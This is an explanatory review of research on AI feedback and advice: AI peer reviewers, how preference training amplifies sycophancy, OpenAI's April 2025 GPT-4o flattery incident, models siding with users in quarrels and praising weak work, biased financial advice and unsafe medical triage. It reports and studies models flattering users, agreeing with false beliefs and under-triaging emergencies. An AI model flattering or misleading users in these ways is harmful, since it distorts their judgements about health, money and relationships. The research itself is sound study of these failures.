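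Results in other fields are similar. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the two best systems found 61% and 71% of the planted errors in astrophysics papers, and 77% and 81% in machine-learning papers. Two systems tuned for machine-learning papers found less than 3% in either field, so results depend heavily on the system. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) covered eight fields, and Litvak gives its best result as 71.6%. Even a perfect reviewer might not have reached 100% on that test, because when the researchers checked 40 of their planted errors by hand, two turned out not to be errors and five were ambiguous.

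Tests like these show how many errors a model misses, but not how often it raises a false alarm. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments and caught 71 errors. The other 441 comments may identify real faults in the original papers or be false alarms, and Litvak did not check them.

### Whether the criticisms are right

The best evidence on false alarms comes from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026). Forty-five scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' reviewers and the rest from three models, which could also read the papers' code and search the web. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct and had sufficient evidence, and scored its significance from 0 to 2. The last column of the table shows how many criticisms were correct, well supported and of the highest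 significance.

| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance | Passed on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 1.39 | 48.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 1.30 | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 50.2% |

About one in six of the models' criticisms was wrong or unclear, compared with one in thirteen of the best human reviewer's. The models' correct criticisms mattered more on average.

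The models lead in the last column partly because of the study's rules. Each model could make at most five criticisms per paper, while people could make as many as they liked and often included small points. Across the study, the best human reviewers' criticisms received 544 ratings that passed on all three counts, and GPT-5.2's received 259. An author would get a higher proportion of useful comments from the model but more useful comments in total from the person.

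The scientists' most common complaint was that the models' reviews showed ignorance of normal practice in the field. GPT-5.2, for example, criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing details that CERN, the European physics laboratory, normally keeps internal. The next most common complaint was that models were too harsh about minor points. Models also reported things as missing that were there. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of air pollution in China for not correcting for a known bias, although the paper described the correction and gave its equation. But the scientists praised the models for checking statistics and reading code, which reviewers often don't have time to do.

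Asking a second model helps, but less than asking a second person. In the pairs of comments that Kim and colleagues compared, two models made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 21% of the time, and two people did so about 3% of the time. Litvak nevertheless found that pooling the general models raised the total from 71 errors to 91, probably because the systems in that study made between 12 and 70 comments per paper. Models with only five comments to make tend to choose the same prominent problems, but their longer lists differ more. Pooling also gives the author far more to check, since the eleven systems in Litvak's main results made 3,641 comments on ten papers.

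### Whether the work improves

A correct criticism is useful only if the author can act on it. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest randomised trial of AI feedback, which took place at the ICLR 2025 conference. A system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 read each review and suggested to the reviewer how to make vague comments more specific, pointed to parts of the paper that answered the reviewer's questions, and flagged unprofessional remarks. When one reviewer asked how the method performed on Llama, the system pointed out that the paper already gave results for Llama 2, and the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead.

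Of the 18,946 reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Because feedback was assigned at random, most of that difference must be due to the feedback. Reviewers adopted about 18% of the individual suggestions.

Whether the reviews got better is less certain. Two AI researchers compared the original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 cases. But Thakkar and colleagues chose these cases from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions they received, so the figure doesn't apply to everyone who received feedback. The revised reviews were also longer, and Thakkar and colleagues cite earlier work showing that people tend to overrate long reviews. The trial also didn't measure whether the papers improved. Authors wrote slightly longer replies to reviewers who had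 been offered feedback, but the papers' acceptance rate did not change significantly.

The system's design probably contributed to its success. It had a narrow task, a separate step to remove trivial comments, and automatic tests that each piece of feedback had to pass. Its feedback rarely included claims that a reviewer had misunderstood a paper, because each such claim needed an exact supporting quotation. A writer who asks a chatbot for feedback on her story has none of these safeguards.

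### Feedback that impresses and feedback that helps

Many studies measure only whether people like the feedback. Thakkar and colleagues describe a survey in which 57.4% of 308 researchers found GPT-4's comments on their papers helpful. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) reports that 31% to 39% of GPT-4's points also appeared in human reviews, about the same overlap as between two human reviewers. Neither figure measures whether the papers improved.

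*“Messy” tasks vs. hard-to-verify tasks*, a short online essay, describes how its author found models' comments on a philosophical piece useful, but concludes that this doesn't mean models are good at tasks with no clear answer. A model can learn to make suggestions that please the writer because the writer's reaction is easy to observe, but it is much harder to observe whether a suggestion makes the piece better for its readers. Pleasing the writer and improving the piece probably go together to some extent, but the writer's reaction can't show how closely.

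*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 24 students new to machine learning had to find faults in two programs, with the help of a different chatbot for each. One chatbot went along with the student's mistaken ideas and the other corrected them, but they were otherwise designed to behave alike. With the agreeable chatbot, students corrected fewer of their misconceptions, relied more on unhelpful advice and did significantly worse on the task. Yet they rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they had noticed no difference. The results show that a user's satisfaction can be a poor guide to whether feedback has helped. They don't show how often ordinary chatbots do such harm, because the study was small and the researchers made the agreeable chatbot agree on purpose.

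### How ratings become flattery

Developers often train models to satisfy people, using reward models that predict which answers people prefer. If people slightly prefer answers that agree with them, those answers get a slightly higher reward.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how training can turn a small preference into a large change in behaviour. In the simplest case, every answer either agrees with a user's false belief or corrects it, and nothing else affects the reward. Their model then gives:

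odds of agreeing after training = odds before × [q / (1 − q)]^β

Here q is the share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer, and β is how strongly training pushes the model towards high rewards. If q is below one half, the same formula makes agreement less common. The table shows what happens when 60% of raters prefer agreement:

| Chance of agreeing before training | β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
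| 1% | 1.5% | 3.3% | 7.1% |
| 20% | 27% | 46% | 65% |
| 50% | 60% | 77% | 88% |

The top row is like a question about a well-known fact, such as the date of the San Francisco earthquake, where training has little to amplify, while the bottom row is like asking whether a story is good. So the same preference among raters affects judgements much more than established facts.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether real rewards have this bias, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they collected 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. On about 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When the researchers had a model write several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, agreement rose on those questions and fell on the others, as the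 theory predicts. Corrections scored higher on most questions, so training on preferences does not always produce sycophancy.

Researchers disagree about how much of the problem comes from the raters. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of human choices. In one, made by paid workers for Anthropic, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, and the rest were ties. The researchers conclude that the preference for agreeable answers is weak and is often strongest where the user was right and agreeing was therefore appropriate.

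There are two reasons not to be reassured by this. First, if ties are left out, the agreeable answer won about 59% of the time, close to the 60% in the table, and strong training can turn that preference into a large effect. Second, on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, the preference was much stronger for mistaken claims about morality and personal relationships, where the agreeable answer won 23.4 percentage points more often than it lost. But in a third collection, which drew on people in five countries, the agreeable answer lost slightly more often than it won. The preference evidently depends a lot on who rates the answers and what they have to judge.

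Rubrics can introduce the same bias without any human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small model on each set of criteria and on an opposite set. For all 20 values, the model agreed inappropriately more often after training on the original criteria than on the opposite ones, though the average gap was only 3 percentage points. The researchers had picked values likely to cause problems, and 20 random ones gave mixed results.

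### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

The best-documented case of flattery is an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. The updated model praised users too readily, encouraged impulsive decisions and reinforced users' anger and doubts. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thinks that this reward, together with other changes, weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and did not publish a test of each change on its own, so the incident supports the explanation that ratings cause flattery but doesn't prove that the ratings were the main cause.

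Before the release, the new version did well in automatic tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went with the users' reactions. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. A trial that measures whether users like a model can't detect flattery, because flattery is one of the reasons they like it.

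### Who was in the wrong

People also ask for verdicts on their own conduct. Suppose the writer used her brother's divorce in her story, and he is furious. She asks a model whether she did anything wrong. The model has only her account, and she has a stake in the answer.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how eleven models respond to such questions. The headline result is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, which appears to mean 49 percentage points. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the paper labels each model's result with its difference from that figure. The differences average 48, which would put the models at about 87%.

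These rates count only answers that took a clear side, which a typical model gave to just 885 of the 3,027 advice questions. The result therefore shows that models usually sided with the user when they took a side, not that they approved of nearly everything users described. Across 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest actions, the average endorsement rate was 47%, again counting only answers that took a side.

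The most quoted result comes from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues took 2,000 posts in which readers had voted against the poster, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

Reddit's votes are a reasonable though imperfect standard for quarrels with a clear verdict, at least for American social norms. The voters are volunteers from a particular online culture, and some may follow earlier votes. They have only one side's account, but so does the model, and the voters still found against the person who wrote it. The researchers got similar results when they used paid workers' judgements instead.

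Comparing the models' 51% with the human 0% is less fair. The human figure is 0% only because the researchers selected posts where the majority had gone against the poster, and individual voters often disagree with the majority. Random answers would also have favoured the poster half the time. The 51% therefore shows that models are unreliable on these cases, but doesn't show on its own that they are biased towards the user. The result for general advice is better evidence of bias, because people endorsed the user's action in some of those cases and not in others.

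### What one flattering answer does

The same researchers ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined a quarrel in which others had judged them in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds.

The flattering chatbot made people surer that they were right. In the live conversations, they were surer by about 1 point on a 7-point scale, and less willing to repair the relationship by about half a point. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels. When participants wrote a message to the other person, about 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

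The experiments had no neutral condition, so they can't separate the effect of flattery from that of criticism. Some people in the live conversations may have been in the right, in which case their greater confidence wasn't a mistake. The study also measured people's intentions, not whether they reconciled. It does show that the model's verdict affects what people plan to do, even after a single conversation.

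People nevertheless rated the flattering answers 9–15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use that model again. The appeal of flattery seems to have a limit. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, gave about 1,000 people replies that ranged from critical to gushing. Trust rose with moderate support and fell when the praise became extreme. Cheng and colleagues compared only two kinds of reply, so the two results are compatible. A developer that trains on users' reactions would then have reason to avoid obvious flattery but not the milder kind, which is harder to notice.

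### Praise for weak work

Agreement and praise are different things. A model can tell a writer that her ending doesn't work and still call her a remarkable talent. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, measured praise separately:

excess praise = praise given − praise warranted (or zero, if that is negative)

How much praise a person deserves depends on how good their contribution is and how well someone like them would normally do. "Great job" is fine for a five-year-old who solves a sum, but excessive for an engineer who solves the same one.

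By this measure, 12% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers contained excessive praise, compared with 15% for GPT-5.4, 29% for Qwen3 30B and 32% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Rates varied much more by subject than by model. Sonnet's rate was 0.3% in chemistry and 1.3% in economics, but 41.9% when the user had written an argument about a moral question. GPT-5.4's rate on these arguments was 53.9%. Sonnet described the meaningless sentence "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance" as having a "poetic, contemplative quality".

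Whether praise is excessive is itself a judgement. Vennemeyer and colleagues fitted their measure to labels that two of them had assigned, and two experienced teachers agreed with those labels only moderately (average kappa 0.454). A stricter or more generous standard would change all the percentages, but it could hardly explain a gap as wide as the one between chemistry and moral reasoning. A chemistry answer is right or wrong, which limits how much praise a model can plausibly give it, while there is no comparable limit for a moral argument or a short story.

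### What makes a model more likely to agree

Models differ widely in how often they agree when they shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 14 of them 3,298 messages, each containing a doubtful claim. Each claim had a reference label, so the researchers could count only inappropriate agreement. The rate ranged from 0.18% for the best model to 47.88% for the worst. The models included GPT-4o Mini, which is older and smaller, as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from early 2026. Developers can evidently reduce this kind of sycophancy a great deal.

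Inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average when a one-paragraph profile of the user came just before the message. It rose in all 14 models, by 0.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect, so the extra text alone can't be the cause. Many chatbots now store facts about their users and add them to later conversations, which could have a similar effect. However, the profiles tested were synthetic and more explicit than what a chatbot might remember about a real person.

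Models also agreed inappropriately more often when the user seemed closed to disagreement (34% of messages) than when the user seemed open to it (14%). The messages differed in other ways too, so adding "please be honest" to a question may have a smaller effect. It is still worrying that models agreed inappropriately more often with the users who most needed correction.

### Asking for franker feedback

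Users have several ways to ask for a more honest answer, and the evidence supports some of them better than others.

One way to reduce flattery is to hide who wrote the work. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *BASIL*. They asked models for probabilities, such as how likely it was that an action was immoral, and added an opinion credited either to the user or to an unnamed third party. A model can reasonably treat an opinion as evidence, but the opinion should count equally whoever holds it, so any extra shift towards the user's opinion is sycophancy. The researchers found robust evidence of such a shift. This supports presenting a draft as somebody else's or, better, giving no opinion of it at all, since a third party's opinion can also influence the answer. However, the study tested opinions rather than drafts, and a model may assume that whoever pastes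 in a story also wrote it.

Evidence on how user profiles affect flattery also gives some support to starting a new conversation with memory switched off. This removes only the flattery that depends on information the model has about the user.

Asking a model for faults works well when the request is for specific ones. Kim and colleagues built a reviewing tool that let GPT-5.4 make up to 15 criticisms of a paper instead of five. The average number rose from 3.6 to 7.4, and the share that were correct, significant and well supported stayed at about 95%. The tool also found 42% of the good criticisms that human reviewers had made, up from 27%. Models graded the criticisms, but they had agreed with experts about as often as experts agreed with one another. It probably helped that the model had to support each criticism with quotations and could stop before reaching 15. Requiring exactly 15 might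 well have produced trivial ones.

Asking a model for a harsh verdict is much less useful than asking it for particular faults. When Ho and colleagues told models to be stricter about research plans, the models rejected far more of both the sound and the unsound plans, and on average were no better at telling them apart. A writer who tells a model to be brutal will probably get a harsher review whether her story is good or bad, so she learns little from the verdict. She can still learn something from a particular fault that she can find on the page.

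Changing only the tone of a reply does not protect against flattery. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, flattery affected participants' judgement about equally whether they got warm, chatty replies or neutral, machine-like ones. For a quarrel, it may be more useful to ask the model how the other person would describe what happened, because the flattering replies were less likely to consider that person's side. The experiments did not test this request directly.

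Asking a model to compare two openings avoids some of the flattery, because it can't rate each above the other. This works only if the writer doesn't reveal which one she prefers or wrote last, and asks again with the order reversed. But the model may still judge badly. General models did little better than guessing in the test by Ying and colleagues, where there was no author to flatter.

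## Advice on health and money, and when users trust it

Advice about health or money usually requires both facts and judgement. The right answer also depends on the person's circumstances, which are available to the model only if the person mentions them.

### What one money question contains

The NPR report *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* (Michigan Public, 2026) describes how David Kendrick, an IT manager in Ohio, asked ChatGPT whether to put more of a pay rise towards his debts or into his Roth IRA. A Roth IRA is a US retirement account that people pay into from taxed income and later draw on tax-free. ChatGPT suggested the Roth IRA, and he followed the advice.

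The table marks what a full answer to his question needs:

| What the answer needs | Kind of material | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Paying off a debt saves its interest for certain, while returns on shares are uncertain | Textbook knowledge | The model |
| The tax rules and yearly payment limits for a Roth IRA | Textbook knowledge, some of it changing each year | The model, with a search for current limits |
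| The interest rate on each debt | Personal detail | Kendrick |
| His emergency savings and the security of his job | Personal detail | Kendrick |
| How much being free of debt matters to him | Values | Kendrick |
| How large a fall in his investments he could tolerate | Values | Kendrick |

A single missing detail can reverse the answer. Suppose someone has $5,000 and could either invest it in shares or pay off debt. If shares return 7% a year on average, investing would earn an expected $350 in the first year. Paying off a credit card at 22% would save $1,100 in interest, so that is the better choice. Paying off a loan at 3% would save only $150, which favours investing. If the loan charges 6.5%, the choice is between a certain $325 and an uncertain $350, and the answer depends mostly on how the person feels about risk and debt. A model can explain all of this without any personal details,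 but it can't sensibly recommend one option without the interest rate.

A model may still give a firm answer when it lacks such details. Danielle Harrison, a financial planner in Missouri, told a model that her husband was joining her firm and asked how to structure the business. It firmly told her that she needed to be an S corporation, then recommended an LLC after she pressed it and added more information. An LLC can choose to be taxed as an S corporation, so the two answers aren't strict alternatives, which weakens the example. The model may also have changed its answer because she pressed it, not because of what she added.

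Finance experts in the NPR report think AI advice works best for very basic questions and for users who supply a lot of data in a detailed prompt. This fits the table, because a basic question needs only textbook knowledge and a detailed prompt supplies the information that textbooks lack. Many people's questions go beyond the basics but don't include that much detail.

### A lifetime of following a model's financial advice

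Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) tested advice on questions written by ordinary people in *AI Financial Advice*, the main study behind the NPR report. They asked 1,000 US adults to describe their finances to a model and request advice on spending and investing. The descriptions averaged 43 words, and about a third contained no specific numbers. Vereckey, in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, quotes a typical request: "Where should I invest starting with $50 and consistently adding $25 a month after?" The quoted question doesn't mention the person's age, debts or reason for saving.

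The researchers then simulated 1,000 people from age 22 onwards as they changed jobs, lost jobs and lived through market rises and falls. For each simulated year, they took a request from a real person of similar age, income and employment, replaced its figures with the simulated person's, and sent it to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A second model turned the advice into dollar amounts, which the simulated person followed exactly. The researchers compared the results with what respondents did and with life-cycle theory, the standard economic account of how to spread spending, saving and risk over a lifetime.

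The advice was good on the basics. A third of the real respondents owned no shares, and in every age group more than a fifth had less than $10,000. Nearly all the simulated people who followed the advice owned shares, mainly through diversified funds, and virtually all had more than $10,000 by age 30. They also took less risk after about age 45. But most of this improvement came from following the advice year after year. Following it once would raise share ownership among respondents by only 5 to 10 percentage points. The study doesn't show how many people would follow the advice.

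The advice was worse when circumstances changed. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by about half and, following the model's advice, they cut their spending by a similar percentage, even when they had enough savings to avoid this. Under life-cycle theory, they would use those savings and barely cut their spending. The model also seldom advised people to rebalance, which means selling some of the investments that have grown to restore the intended mix.

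The advice also contained a value judgement that few users had asked for. Life-cycle theory allows people to differ in how patient they are, and represents this with a number β:

value of a lifetime's spending = u(c₀) + βu(c₁) + β²u(c₂) + …

Here c₀ is this year's spending, c₁ is next year's, and u measures how much the person values a year's spending. Economists normally expect β to be slightly below 1, because people care somewhat less about the distant future. The β that best reproduces GPT-5.2's advice is 1.034. With that β, the value of spending ten years from now counts for about 40% more than the value of spending today (1.034¹⁰ ≈ 1.40). Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that such advice could make sense if people usually save less than an adviser tells them to. Someone who follows it exactly would give up a lot of spending while young.

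Missing details explain less of the model's weakness than the table might suggest. When the researchers added each simulated person's full figures to the ordinary requests, the advice after a job loss hardly changed. They got better results with a more elaborate prompt that stated assumptions about investment returns, taxes and Social Security, and told the model to act as an adviser trained in life-cycle planning. Spending then fell less after a job loss and recovered sooner, and β dropped to 0.99, but the advice on rebalancing did not improve. The ordinary users had therefore left out principles as well as figures, and people can't easily ask a model to apply a principle they don't know.

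The people who know least about money may get worse advice. Advice requested by people who got at least one of five financial literacy questions wrong led to 4.1% less wealth at age 60 than advice requested by people who got them all right. Advice requested by people who had not used AI for financial advice led to 5.7% less than advice requested by people who had.

Women's requests led to 4.1% less wealth at retirement than men's, mainly because the model recommended putting less into shares. Choukhmane and colleagues took requests that didn't reveal the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. The model recommended putting 1.50 percentage points less into diversified shares that year when the request was written by a woman and labelled as a woman's than when it was written by a man and labelled as a man's. Differences in what women wrote accounted for 0.96 points,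 or about two-thirds, and the label for 0.54. Vereckey applies this split to the gap in wealth at retirement, but the researchers measured it only for a single year's advice. The effect of the label isn't necessarily a mistake, since women live longer on average and may face different risks to their income, but the label doesn't show whether those averages apply to the person asking.

The University of Georgia's *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* describes another study in which advice also varied with the chatbot used and the race of the person in a hypothetical scenario, though the advice wasn't necessarily incorrect. Choukhmane and colleagues found no clear effect when they added race labels.

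A newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave similar advice to GPT-5.2. When the researchers sent each request to the same model five times, the recommended spending typically varied by about $3,200 a year (the median standard deviation), and the recommended proportion in shares by 6.5 percentage points. The study doesn't settle questions like Kendrick's, because the simulated people could not borrow, so they never had to choose between paying off a debt and investing.

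### Where medical information gets lost

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) compared models working alone with members of the public using the same models. They recruited 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant imagined being a patient in up to two of ten scenarios, which covered conditions from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants had to choose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice.

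Three doctors wrote the scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care. Four others listed the relevant conditions without seeing the intended answers. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

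When the researchers gave the models the full text of a scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so at most 34.5% of the time, and the control group did so 47% of the time, according to heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*.

Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which shows where the information went missing:

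| Stage | At least one relevant condition named |
|---|---|
| Model with the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Model's replies to a participant | about 69% |
| Participant's final answer | at most 34.5% |

About 26 percentage points of the drop occurred because the models never mentioned a relevant condition. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In nine of those, the user never mentioned any further symptoms. Some users also asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which limited what the model was likely to suggest.

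An even larger loss, of at least 34 points, came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they were only slightly better than random at choosing among the model's suggestions. The scoring didn't penalise wrong conditions, so participants would have named a relevant condition about twice as often if they had copied everything the model suggested.

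The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

Adam Mahdi, one of the researchers, told Science News in *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that AI has the medical knowledge but people struggle to get useful advice from it. This describes the results for naming conditions well, but it fits the results for choosing care less well, because even with the full scenario, the models chose the right level of care only 56.3% of the time. Participants chose it about 43% of the time, with or without a model. Deciding how urgently a patient needs care involves more judgement than listing possible causes, because it requires weighing the chance of something serious against the burden of an unnecessary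 trip to hospital.

The participants were acting out a scenario and weren't ill. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or might be too frightened to. The data are also from late 2024, and developers have since released much stronger models.

### Newer models and trained users

Newer models haven't clearly become better at deciding what care someone needs. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, gave 45 written cases to 22 ChatGPT models, ten times each. The models had to choose between emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care. The best model, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time. Newer models were no better overall, although models trained to reason had improved at recognising cases that people could treat themselves.

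ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched for consumers in January 2026, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergency cases in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. It recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but it told patients with a dangerous complication of diabetes to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It was also more likely to change its advice on borderline cases, usually towards less urgent care, when the description said that family or friends had played down the symptoms. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the format of such tests partly explains the failures. If so, the failure rate in ordinary conversations could be higher or lower than 52%.

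People with medical training have gained much more from models than Bean and colleagues' participants did. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those who used a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. On a case of a rare disease that inflames the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and 0%.

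Training probably helped the students recognise a good suggestion. The model could also help more with these diseases, because few students could identify the rare one unaided. Bean and colleagues, by contrast, chose common conditions that people might already know or could easily look up. The trial therefore doesn't show that a newer model would have helped the public more.

Even specialists sometimes accepted a wrong answer from an AI system. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions, then could change their answers after seeing the answer and cited sources from a system called CORA. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their 215 wrong answers and changed 23 of their 521 right answers, about 4%, to wrong ones. CORA presumably agreed with most of their right answers, so that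 4% understates how often they gave up a right answer when CORA gave a wrong one.

### Getting the model to ask

Doctors don't expect patients to know which symptoms matter, so they ask about them. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most medical tests of language models skip this stage by giving the model a case that is already written up. A high score on such a test shows that a model can diagnose a complete case, but not that it can get the necessary information from a patient.

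*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) suggests that models may miss what a patient has left out because pretraining doesn't teach them to notice missing information. This is plausible, and in Litvak's test of reviewing tools, the errors that every system missed were also omissions. But developers can change this behaviour by instructing or training a model to ask questions.

In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tested such instructions in the largest trial of this kind. They randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of a symptom chatbot built on Google's Gemini. One version left users to decide what to mention, as most chatbots do. The other four questioned them before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. For 517 people who reported a diagnosis from a healthcare provider, doctors judged whether the chatbot's top five suggestions included it.

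The chatbot's suggestions included the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time when it asked standard medical questions and 72.1% when it chose its own, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper reports that accuracy was 27.57% higher on average with questioning than without. If this is a relative increase, as the paper's significance tests suggest, accuracy without questioning was about 59%.

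The chatbot's questions therefore seem to recover much of the information that users leave out. But the trial scored the chatbot's list of diagnoses, not what people did after reading it. In Bean and colleagues' study, the largest loss came after the model had made a good suggestion. The chatbot also did better than doctors who read the same conversations, but those doctors couldn't ask their own questions.

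People don't seem to mind answering questions before they get advice. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, had 130 people discuss their own health questions with two Google chatbots in random order, without knowing which was which. Participants preferred the one that asked for missing details, and rated it more helpful and better suited to their situation. Users prefer flattery, but this trial suggests they also prefer a model that asks good questions, so training on their preferences need not discourage a model from asking. Google researchers ran both trials on their own company's models, and Sayres and colleagues measured satisfaction but not whether the advice was right.

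### Whether people still distrust machines on subjective matters

Before chatbots were common, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) found in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* that people were less willing to rely on an algorithm for tasks that seemed subjective, such as recommending a romantic partner, than for tasks that seemed objective, such as analysing data. This was partly because they believed algorithms lack the emotional and intuitive abilities that subjective tasks need. When the researchers made an algorithm seem more humanlike in these abilities, people became more willing to use it for subjective tasks.

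Many people now ask chatbots about personal matters. In a Gallup survey that 404 Media reported in November 2026, 68% of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 had asked AI for advice. The survey measured use, not trust, and didn't compare advice with facts, so it can't show whether people still trust machines less on subjective matters than on factual ones. A person may ask a chatbot about a quarrel and give the answer little weight. If young people do still distrust machines on subjective matters, most of them ask for advice anyway.

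*Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people reported following a model's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. People don't seem to follow advice blindly, since few participants in another experiment adopted moral advice that the model justified badly. Good advice and good reasons often go together, but models can also argue persuasively for bad advice.

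### Conversational style and a button to check

The way chatbots write may be weakening the old distrust. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by the communication researchers Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. They told 477 participants that the study was a test of a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one of several prepared questions and got a false answer, in either a more or a less conversational style. One answer claimed that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

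People found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. They were also less inclined to think that machines lack intuition and subjective judgement, a belief very close to the one Castelo and colleagues had identified. A conversational style can therefore increase trust on subjective matters without making the model better at them.

Liao and Sundar also tested ways to encourage checking. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, some had to click a button to check the answer before continuing, some could click one if they wished, and the rest had no such option. The icon alone didn't lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. When checking was optional, nearly half did it.

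People who were already sceptical were probably more likely to click, which may explain part of that effect. The required button avoids this problem because everyone in that group had to use it. But every answer in the experiment was false, so lower trust was always an improvement. The results don't show whether checking helps people tell true answers from false ones or only makes them more suspicious of all answers.

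### How well trust follows reliability

If users based their trust only on the type of task, it would roughly match how reliable models are. Someone who trusts models on facts but not on opinions will be right to accept the date of the San Francisco earthquake and to doubt a verdict on her own story. But she will trust a model too much when it names the deputy recorder, and she will give too little weight to a specialised system's election forecast.

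People are worse at telling good advice from bad within a single subject. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers to health questions from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The physicians rated the three clearly differently, and judged ChatGPT the most accurate and least likely to cause harm. The laypeople rated all three favourably and gave them similar ratings. They also tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians had rated those answers more accurate and complete. With so few raters, these results could easily change in a larger study, but they agree with Bean and colleagues' finding that people do barely better than chance when choosing among a model's suggestions.

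Users' satisfaction with financial advice is similarly hard to interpret. The data company JD Power surveyed 4,000 people, and 40% had used AI to help manage their finances in the previous three months, according to the NPR report. More than a third of those users said it had helped them make smarter decisions, about the same as the proportion who said so of their bank's advice. But a person who follows GPT-5.2's advice to halve her spending after losing her job may never learn that her savings could have made this unnecessary.

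Users are therefore most likely to misplace their trust when they can't recognise a mistake and no later result reveals it. Verification tools can help with the factual parts of an answer, such as whether ginger cures cancer or how the tax rules treat a Roth IRA. They won't help Kendrick decide how much he values being free of debt, or notice an interest rate that neither he nor the model mentioned.
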